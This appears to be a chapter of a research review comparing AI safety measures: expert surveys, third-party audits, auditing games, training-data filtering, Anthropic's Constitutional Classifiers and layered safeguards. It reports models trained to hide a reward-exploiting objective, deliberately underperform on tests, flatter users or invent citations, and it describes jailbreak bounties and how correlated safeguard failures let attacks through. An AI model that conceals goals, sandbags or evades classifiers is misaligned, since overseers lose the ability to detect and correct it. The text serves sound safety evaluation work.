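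The table shows the share of experts who somewhat or strongly agreed that a measure would be effective against each risk, and the share who put it in their top ten. If the experts had chosen at random, each measure would have been in 37% of the top-ten lists.

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democracy | CBRN | Bias | In top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 91% | 72% | 91% | 70% | 55% |
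| Risk assessment before release | 82% | 70% | 86% | 78% | 53% |
| Third-party audit before release | 79% | 62% | 87% | 79% | 64% |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 74% | 59% | 79% | 63% | 49% |
| Adversarial robustness | 64% | 45% | 68% | 54% | 33% |
| Bug bounties | 57% | 41% | 64% | 58% | 32% |
| Data curation | 51% | 41% | 71% | 66% | 33% |
| Harmlessness training | 37% | 37% | 46% | 51% | 17% |

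Incident reporting had the highest agreement for three of the four risks. Several experts compared it with aviation, where crews and airlines report near-misses as well as crashes, though one warned that too many reports could make the important ones hard to find. Audits were the most popular choice for the top ten, at 64%, compared with 55% for incident reporting. In a group this small, that difference could easily be due to chance, but the difference between audits and harmlessness training could not.

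The order also depends on the risk, which a single overall ranking would hide. Data curation, or selecting and filtering what a model learns from, did poorly on democracy and fairly well on CBRN harms. For bias, 47% of respondents strongly agreed that it would work, the largest such share for any of the 27 measures. The difference between bias and democracy makes sense, because a model can learn prejudice from its training text, but a politician can use a model to spread lies even if its training data was sound.

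Neither red teaming nor synthetic training data was on the list. Respondents discussed red teaming as part of third-party audits, and some proposed a coordinated version of it as an extra measure. Bug bounties and adversarial robustness (making a model resist attacks) are related to red teaming but distinct from it. The methods closest to synthetic data are data curation and harmlessness training (training a model to avoid harmful replies). Both can use AI-written text but don't require it.

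Harmlessness training came third from last in the top-ten lists, but that doesn't mean most experts thought it useless, since those who didn't agree that it was effective include people who were neutral or didn't know. The experts also answered before the 2026 experiments on AI-written training text. The results might have changed their opinion of training, with Anthropic's raising it and OpenAI's lowering it again.

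### An assumption that favours audits

Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. This was a reasonable way to focus respondents on the measures rather than the politics, but it means their answers don't account for whether the measures would be adopted in practice.

The assumption helps some measures much more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit would prevent 30% of some harm if the company fixed everything the auditors found, and that a new kind of safety training would prevent 10%. Under the survey's assumption, the audit prevents three times as much harm as the training. If the company fixes only a fifth of what the auditors find, the audit prevents 6%, while the training still prevents 10% because it doesn't depend on anyone acting on a report. The survey's ranking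 may therefore be right only for countries with a strict AI regulator.

Ethics boards benefit from the assumption too, and their own score is unknown. The survey included them in "risk-focused governance structures", which 59–79% of respondents thought effective. That item also covers board risk committees, chief risk officers, internal audit teams and rules that require several people to authorise a decision. An expert could have rated it effective while trusting chief risk officers but thinking ethics boards useless, or the reverse. The item also doesn't distinguish boards that can stop a release from boards that can only object, although cases such as Axon's suggest that this difference matters a great deal.

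### Research priorities, laws and catastrophes

Three later surveys, sometimes mentioned alongside these two, rank other things. In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2025 *Expert Survey*, 53 specialists rated 105 areas of research on importance and tractability (how likely work in the area is to make progress). Each specialist rated only some of the areas, so fewer than 53 people rated any one area. Six of the ten areas rated most promising were ways of evaluating dangerous capabilities.

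A high rank in that survey means that more research looks worthwhile, not that the method already works. Researchers may want to study capability tests because the current ones are poor. Conversely, the specialists thought that protecting a model's weights from theft was highly important but hard to make progress on, and a company choosing what to do next month should probably still protect its weights.

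RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports on three Delphi rounds held with 24 American experts in January and February 2025. The experts judged how desirable and how feasible 11 categories of measures were as ways to make developers reduce the chance of a catastrophe. They were unenthusiastic about most of the categories and had become more sceptical about feasibility by the end. They found incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, the most promising. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what ranked near the bottom.

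This result can be reconciled with that of Uuk and colleagues, whose experts liked audits best, because the two groups considered different questions. Uuk's respondents judged how well audits would work if the law required them and a competent regulator enforced them. RAND's panel had to consider whether such a law was desirable and achievable in the United States, and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely for the next five to ten years. Some real disagreement may remain, since RAND's panel was also unsure that strict rules were desirable. The panel had only 24 members, so two or three different people could have changed the order.

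The largest survey is a Delphi study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led by Alexander Saeri, which asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by late 2030. The experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the risks if developers and governments carried on as they were. With "pragmatic mitigations", the chance stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

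The drop from 18 risks above 10% to five can be a misleading sign of support for safety measures, because a risk that falls from 11% to 9% counts as much as one that falls from 20% to 9%. Some estimates did fall substantially. The experts gave competition between AI developers a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, and 10% or less with the measures in place. They judged the measures as a package, so the study can't show which one they thought would lower the risk.

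The probabilities are also hard to take literally. Even with mitigations, the experts put each of the 24 risks above 5%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be more than 70%. The implied figure is lower because the risks overlap heavily. For example, a biological attack planned with AI could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues say the numbers are expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. The thresholds for a catastrophe are also uneven, since few people would consider a loss of $100 billion as bad as a million deaths.

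| Survey | Who answered | What they rated | What the researchers wanted to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | 51 experts, about half from AI labs | 50 practices | Should labs do this? |
| Uuk and colleagues | 76 experts, few from industry | 27 measures | Would this reduce each of four risks if properly enforced? |
| IAPS | 53 specialists | 105 research areas | Is this research important and tractable? |
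| Romanosky and colleagues | 24 American experts | 11 kinds of law and policy | Is this desirable and feasible? |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts | 24 risks | How much harm could this do, with and without mitigations? |

Across these surveys, experts agree more on finding out about a danger than on what to do next. One example is the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which covers limits on a model's risk or capabilities that a company sets in advance. Most participants thought that a company that crosses such a threshold should tell the public and inform the people most concerned, but they did not agree on what else it should do, such as whether it should stop.

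### How a third-party audit works

Audits ranked highest in the one survey that forced experts to choose. To see what an audit involves, suppose a company says its chatbot gives acceptable replies in 91% of difficult conversations about self-harm. The company and the auditor first agree on which claims the auditor will check, by what standard, and who decides what to publish. The auditor then asks for the conversations, finds out how the company picked them, and has its own clinicians grade a sample without seeing the company's grades. It also checks that the company tested the model it will release. It may red-team the chatbot with conversations of its own and interview the staff who would handle an emergency. The company can correct factual errors before the auditor reports.

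Each of these steps depends on access. An auditor who can only chat with the finished product can discover bad replies but can't tell whether the company left its worst results out of the 91%. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposed stricter audits. Auditors would use non-public information to verify a company's claims about safety and security and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from an audit of limited duration at the lowest level to continuous checking at the highest, which should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

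These levels are a useful reminder that "audit" is nearly as elastic a word as "red teaming". Uuk and colleagues specified that the auditors would be independent and have appropriate access, but one respondent may have pictured two weeks of testing and another a permanent team inside the company. Brundage and colleagues' paper explains how audits could become rigorous, and points to the closer scrutiny that company accounts and food already get. It is a proposal, though, and can't show how much harm such audits would prevent. (Brundage also runs an institute that exists to promote them.)

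### What audits have changed

The best evidence that audits can reduce harm comes from outside AI. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants had to have their pollution audited, but each chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors often reported that dirty plants were within the limits. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants in this group reduced their pollution.

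The experiment supports both sides of the argument about AI audits, because it shows that auditing can change what companies do but may achieve very little when the company picks the auditor. Outside assessors of AI models often depend on the developer's invitation, and METR admitted that it had this in mind when it wrote about the attack on Hugging Face. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI, because an AI model can behave differently when it detects a test.

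Some evidence comes from AI as well. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for women with darker skin. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the programs after the results had become public, the error rates for these women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for these women.

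That comparison suggests that publicity made the companies act. It is weaker evidence than the Indian experiment because the companies were not chosen at random. The second test also used the same photographs as the first, so the companies may have improved more on those photographs than on other people's faces. The auditors tested products already on sale, without the companies' permission, whereas the audits that Uuk's respondents favoured would take place before release and need the company's help. No one has yet compared the harm from similar language models with and without such an audit.

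The high rank of audits is plausible, but it rests mostly on analogy. The experts themselves mentioned the lack of standard methods and the need for auditors who are both independent and competent. Some also doubted that an audit could detect slow changes in society.

### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index* that rates AI developers rather than methods. A panel of independent experts grades each leading developer in areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+.

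The index ranks companies. It can show that one developer lets outsiders test its models and another doesn't, and a bad grade may embarrass a company into improving. But the graders have to assume that outside testing is good in order to give credit for it. If a company with high grades later causes fewer accidents, any of its practices might be responsible, or it might employ more careful people.

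### Who gets asked, and about what

The results of an expert survey depend on who counts as an expert. Schuett and colleagues chose people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and someone who thinks that subject is overblown is unlikely to have made a career in it. A reviewer for The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, praised the survey but warned in *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) that it may over-represent safety-minded people.

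Uuk and colleagues invited 303 people, and 76 (a quarter) replied. Only six of the respondents worked in industry, although industry had made up 17% of the invitations. That may partly explain why respondents rated outside scrutiny so highly and why at least 91% of them thought each measure technically feasible, since people who would have to carry out the measures might have seen more obstacles. Three of the researchers who ran the survey, including Uuk, worked at the Future of Life Institute. All the respondents judged the measures for all four risks, but only 12 of them worked on CBRN risks.

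Some people were also involved in more than one survey. Noemi Dreksler helped write both Schuett's and Uuk's. Jessica Newman and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh are on Schuett's public list of respondents and co-wrote the MIT study, many of whose co-authors also served as its experts. When two surveys agree, this overlap is part of the reason, though there is nothing improper about it in a small field.

The choice of measures matters as much as the choice of people. When Uuk and colleagues drew up their list, one of their criteria was whether experts had recommended a measure before. They then cut the list from 37 measures to 27 with the help of 15 people at an AI safety conference. This selection made it likely that the remaining measures would be popular.

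A harder problem is that the experts had little evidence. A cardiologist who says that a drug prevents heart attacks has usually read trials that counted heart attacks. In 2024 nobody had counted how many people were harmed with and without an ethics board, a red team or an audit, and averaging 76 guesses can't supply that missing data. If all the experts rely on the same analogy with aviation, surveying more of them will make the average look more precise without making it more accurate.

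### The case for asking anyway

Defenders of expert surveys can reply that governments have to decide now, and that for some dangers a trial is impossible. No one can exempt half of the world's AI companies from audits to test whether that leads to more epidemics. Experts at least know how the methods are supposed to work and where similar ones have failed, and they can spot flaws in a plan without a trial. For this reason, the roughly 120 pages of written comments in Uuk's survey may be more useful than the percentages.

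There is good reason to survey experts about catastrophes, where there are few alternatives to expert judgement. There is less reason to ask them whether harmlessness training works, because researchers can test it by training two copies of a model, one with the training and one without, and comparing them.

Researchers could also check how good the experts' judgement is. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for fields such as nuclear safety in which experts answer some questions whose answers the researchers already know, and those who do well count for more in the final average. Neither Schuett's survey nor Uuk's did this. A future survey could ask its experts to predict the results of unpublished experiments. One question might have been whether Anthropic's advice conversations would work as well as a far larger set of scenarios that resembled the test. Experts who correctly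 said yes would deserve a little more weight on questions about training, though perhaps not on questions about epidemics.

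## Comparing methods side by side and using them together

Experiments can settle some questions that surveys leave open, such as whether filtering a model's training data protects it better than adding safeguards later. Since 2025, a few teams have compared methods under conditions similar enough for a fair comparison. Others have tested several safeguards together, which is how most companies use them.

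### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a developer has $100,000 to spend on each of two ways to stop its chatbot from giving dangerous advice to distressed users. It could hire a red team and fix the faults the team finds, or train the chatbot on AI-written examples of good replies. The red team's budget would have to cover the fixes, because finding faults doesn't change the model. To learn which method works better, the developer would start with three copies of the same model and leave one unchanged as a baseline. New testers who had seen neither the red team's report nor the training examples would then try to get dangerous advice from all three copies, without knowing which was which. The developer would also record how often each copy refused harmless requests, what it cost to run and whether it had become worse at other tasks.

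Each condition rules out a mistake. If the methods start from different models, the better result may simply come from the better model. Testing one method on self-harm and another on bomb-making can't show which method is better, since one harm may be easier to prevent. A method that gets more money or time has an advantage, as does one whose training data resembles the test. If nobody counts side effects, a method that makes a chatbot refuse every request will score best.

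No one seems to have published this experiment. Kutasov and colleagues met several of its conditions when they trained copies of one Claude model on different synthetic data, but they compared versions of a single method.

### Auditing games

Methods for finding faults are easier to compare, because researchers can plant a fault and see which methods find it. In an auditing game, only the organisers know what the fault is, so they can tell whether an auditor missed it, which is usually impossible in ordinary red teaming.

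In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its replies, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams discovered the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the replies. Access probably mattered, but with only four teams, skill or luck could also explain the difference. In a similar exercise that year, Jordan Taylor and colleagues found that prompts and replies alone weren't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

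People can't play the same auditing game again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each habit with either AI-written documents or example conversations, and used either a weaker or a stronger kind of training to stop the model from confessing. This gave four versions of each habit, or 56 models in total.

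The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the same text budget in every game. It could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. It won if any of its ten final guesses was right, and it played 16 games against each model with each set of tools.

| What the auditor could use | Games won |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper model that wrote many plain texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
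| Chat, and a helper model that got it to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper model that began its replies for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, and reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a way to steer the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The auditor needed the helper model to benefit from the three techniques. When it applied them by itself, it won only 34.5–35.0% of games, no more than with chat alone. It never asked the model to continue a plain text in two-thirds of the games where it could have. A company choosing an auditing tool should therefore test it with whoever will use it.

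Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity had mixed results. They raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average against models that had learned their habit from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by almost four percentage points against models with the stronger training. These results are consistent with Marks and colleagues' result, since their successful teams had the training data as well as the weights.

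The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On these models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. So the best tool depends on how the fault got into the model, and nobody knows which of the 56 models is most like a commercial model with an unintended fault. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted faults may be easier to find.

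Results also differed by habit, which the averages don't show. With Petri's reports, the auditor identified a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 games, against 17 with chat alone. But it identified a habit of withholding information to protect animals in only 37 of 64, against 60 with chat alone. Although Petri did worse overall, a company that ran both kinds of audit would probably catch more habits than with either alone.

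AuditBench doesn't show how often an auditor would report a hidden habit in a model that has none, because every model in it had one and the auditor could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. False accusations are a real danger, since models steered towards honesty by the auditor often produced confessions to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, and the auditor wasted time on false leads.

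### Filtering data or adding safeguards later

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) offers one of the fairest comparisons of ways to prevent harm. The researchers trained several models from scratch, all with the same design, 6.9 billion weights and the same amount of text. One model learned from unfiltered text. For others, the researchers first removed documents that might contain knowledge useful for biological weapons. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the suspicious documents in the last part of the training text and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

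The main alternative was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its internal processing breaks down on dangerous topics. On ordinary questions, the two methods were about equally good at suppressing dangerous knowledge, and both had little effect on general ability.

The methods differed in how well they withstood further training. Filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on some 300 million tokens of text meant to restore the missing knowledge, more than ten times what the safeguards added later withstood. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even when the extra training used harmless encyclopedia articles. This difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

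Circuit breaking largely prevented a model from answering a dangerous question when it was given a passage containing the answer, as it might be from a web search, while a filtered model could still answer. Models with both safeguards resisted the widest range of attacks, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied such a passage.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents containing false biology, hoping this would make them safer than filtering alone. They found no convincing added benefit, and the documents often raised filtered models' scores on dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough biology from the documents to guess well. Guessing was easy on the original test, where always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46%, and the researchers had already removed many questions that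 models could guess. The result is a reason for caution about teaching models false facts, but it has little bearing on documents that describe good behaviour.

The comparison relies on multiple-choice questions, which test knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon. The costs are also hard to compare, because filtering is cheap only for a developer that is about to pretrain a model anyway, whereas circuit breaking works on an existing model. The results may not extend to other harms. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports emerging evidence that filtering works better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

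Hacking is a difficult case because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the increase from one model to the next.

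Maier (2026) says in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot removed the material after pretraining, too late to give the kind of protection O'Brien and colleagues found. Moonshot announced its figures in a launch post, not a technical report. It promised to publish the model's weights by 4 November, but outsiders would also need the version that scored 90.5% to check the size of the reduction.

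### Synthetic data and red teaming in one safeguard

Ranking synthetic data against red teaming sometimes makes little sense because a developer needs both. Anthropic, for example, used synthetic data to build its Constitutional Classifiers and red teaming to test them.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with written rules about what a chatbot may discuss. The chatbot may give a recipe for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model writes examples of allowed and forbidden questions and answers, and the researchers add translations, paraphrases and imitations of known jailbreaks. They train one classifier on these examples to screen what users type and another to screen the chatbot's answer as it appears, so that the system can stop a dangerous answer before it is finished.

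The researchers invited outsiders to attack a prototype, with prizes of up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None found a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, so few people would have wanted to use it.

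Sharma and colleagues then tested a sample of the participants' prompts against different sets of safeguards. About 16% of the attacks succeeded against a model without safety training, 14% against one with Anthropic's usual harmlessness training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The test compares the components well because it used the same prompts and scoring throughout, but the rates would differ for other attacks. The unprotected model's rate was probably only 16% because participants had often disguised their questions so heavily that even this model gave little useful detail.

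Anthropic next built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 AI-generated jailbreak attempts. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The refusal rate on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computation.

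In February 2025 Anthropic challenged the public to break this system. About 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't repair the classifiers during the week. A criminal would have neither advantage, but could take much longer than a week. The challenge also shows that a low average rate can mean little when attackers can share a universal jailbreak.

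In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) later compared that generation of classifiers with three newer designs. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if an attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
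| Older classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, costlier second check | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system is far cheaper than the older one, but the evidence that it is safer is weaker. If the two were equally robust and each vulnerability were an independent event, the final system would still look at least this good by chance about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and prizes between some rounds.

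The fall in needless refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025. Their own version of the older system refused only 0.073%, which is a fairer baseline because it comes from the same study as the 0.05%.

Red teamers spent about 1,700 hours testing the final system and found no universal jailbreak. The bounty programme had also found no universal jailbreak that fully defeated the two-check version, but experts outside the programme found at least one, using automated tools and substantial effort.

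### When safeguards fail together

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues define defence in depth as layering independent safeguards so that if one fails, others still prevent harm. Their 2025 update describes four layers for AI: training, controls on the finished product such as classifiers, monitoring after release, and society's ability to withstand harm. They expect the layers to give much stronger protection when combined, but acknowledge important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compared layering to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection, but cautioned that layering was unlikely to be enough on its own.

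The layers' combined protection depends on whether they fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticizes the common practice of recommending layers without working out how much protection each adds. If three safeguards fail independently and each misses 10% of attacks, together they let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three at once, perhaps because they use a language that none of the safeguards handles well. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. If those other failures are independent, the share that gets through is:

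0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

About 5% of attacks now succeed, 50 times as many as before, although no single safeguard has become worse. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same blind spot would barely help. Adding one that caught half of the attacks in the neglected language, and no other attacks, would cut the success rate to about 2.5%.

Measurements suggest that safeguards often fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier study of seven jailbreak defences on one model. In all 15 measurable pairs, the defences tended to miss the same attacks, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. (0 would mean unrelated failures, and 1 would mean that two defences always failed together.) If two defences each miss 10% of attacks, 3.7–7.8% of all attacks get past both at these correlations, compared with 1% if their failures are independent.

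Most of the association disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty. Some attacks may be hard for every defence, in which case swapping one defence for another of similar strength might not help much. Shared failures among the best safeguards are also difficult to measure. In one test described in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a safeguard blocked 96% of attacks, leaving too few failures to compare with those of the others.

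Safeguards that work in different ways may be less likely to fail together. Cunningham and colleagues combined an ordinary classifier with a probe, a program that reads the protected model's internal activity and uses very little compute. The probe's and classifier's scores agreed less than those of two ordinary classifiers, and the combination stopped more attacks than the pair of classifiers, which used more compute. The researchers chose the weights for the combination using the same attacks they tested it on, which inflates the result, but equal weights worked almost as well.

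Relying on one family of AI models can have the opposite effect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that similar models tend to make the same mistakes when they write, defend and test software, and cites evidence that as models become more capable, their errors become more alike. Anthropic used Claude to help write the training examples for its 2025 classifiers, to serve as the classifiers and to grade answers in the public challenge. The human attackers were a particularly valuable check because they were less likely to make the same mistakes as Claude.

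In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) judged how seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended would fare under seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that pretends to be well behaved during training. Three relatively cheap techniques were vulnerable to the same five conditions: reinforcement learning from human ratings, reinforcement learning from AI ratings, and training a strong model with a weaker supervisor. Combining these three may therefore add much less safety than their number suggests.

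Dung and Mai found debate and representation engineering a more promising pair. In debate, AI systems argue before a human judge, while representation engineering alters the internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty. The only one of the seven conditions that clearly threatens both methods is that a model may apply its safety training in dangerous ways in new situations. But Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general-purpose model trained through debate, so the pair may not work in practice.

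Dung and Mai's analysis is a useful list of shared weaknesses to test for, but it can't show how often the techniques would fail together. They call it exploratory, and some of their judgements are shaky. For example, they list a technique called iterated amplification in their table as safe from deception and collusion between AI systems, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

Developers can learn more by testing safeguards together as well as individually. The Frontier Model Forum notes that safeguards that work well alone can create new weaknesses when combined. It also describes early attempts to estimate how much risk remains with all the safeguards in place, compared with a system that has none. Those estimates rely partly on experts' guesses about how many attackers there are and how hard they would try.

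### Where ethics review fits

None of these experiments tests ethics review, because it produces a decision, and attack success rates can't measure a board's judgement that a company shouldn't sell a product at all. The Frontier Model Forum leaves risk governance out of its report on mitigations. Dung and Mai also leave governance out of their analysis, though they think it is promising as a further layer because it differs so much from the techniques they studied.

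The prototype of Anthropic's classifiers withstood two months of attacks but refused 44% of ordinary traffic. The practical version refused very little, but a universal jailbreak defeated it within a week. Somebody still has to decide how many needless refusals to accept for a lower risk of a chemical attack, because no test can settle that.

Researchers could still compare how well boards and red teams notice problems. They could give both groups the plans for past products, some of which later caused harm, with the names changed. Both would get the same amount of time, and the researchers would count the problems each group found and the harmless products it objected to. This would be an auditing game for ethics boards, but it would test only whether a board notices harms, not whether a company follows its advice. Axon, for example, announced its Taser drone even though its board had opposed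 it.

A company could measure how much ethics review reduces harm by choosing at random which of its products go to the board. Suppose 5% of products cause a serious incident and review would halve that rate (both numbers are invented). The company would need about 900 products in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few companies launch that many, but a large research funder could run a similar trial on grant proposals. The funder would have to leave some risky projects unreviewed, which an ethics board might well refuse to approve.

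Even a good ethics board will probably miss whatever the red team missed if its members see only the red team's report. They are more likely to notice something new if they also speak to the people the product will affect, or ask who might use it in ways the company hasn't planned.
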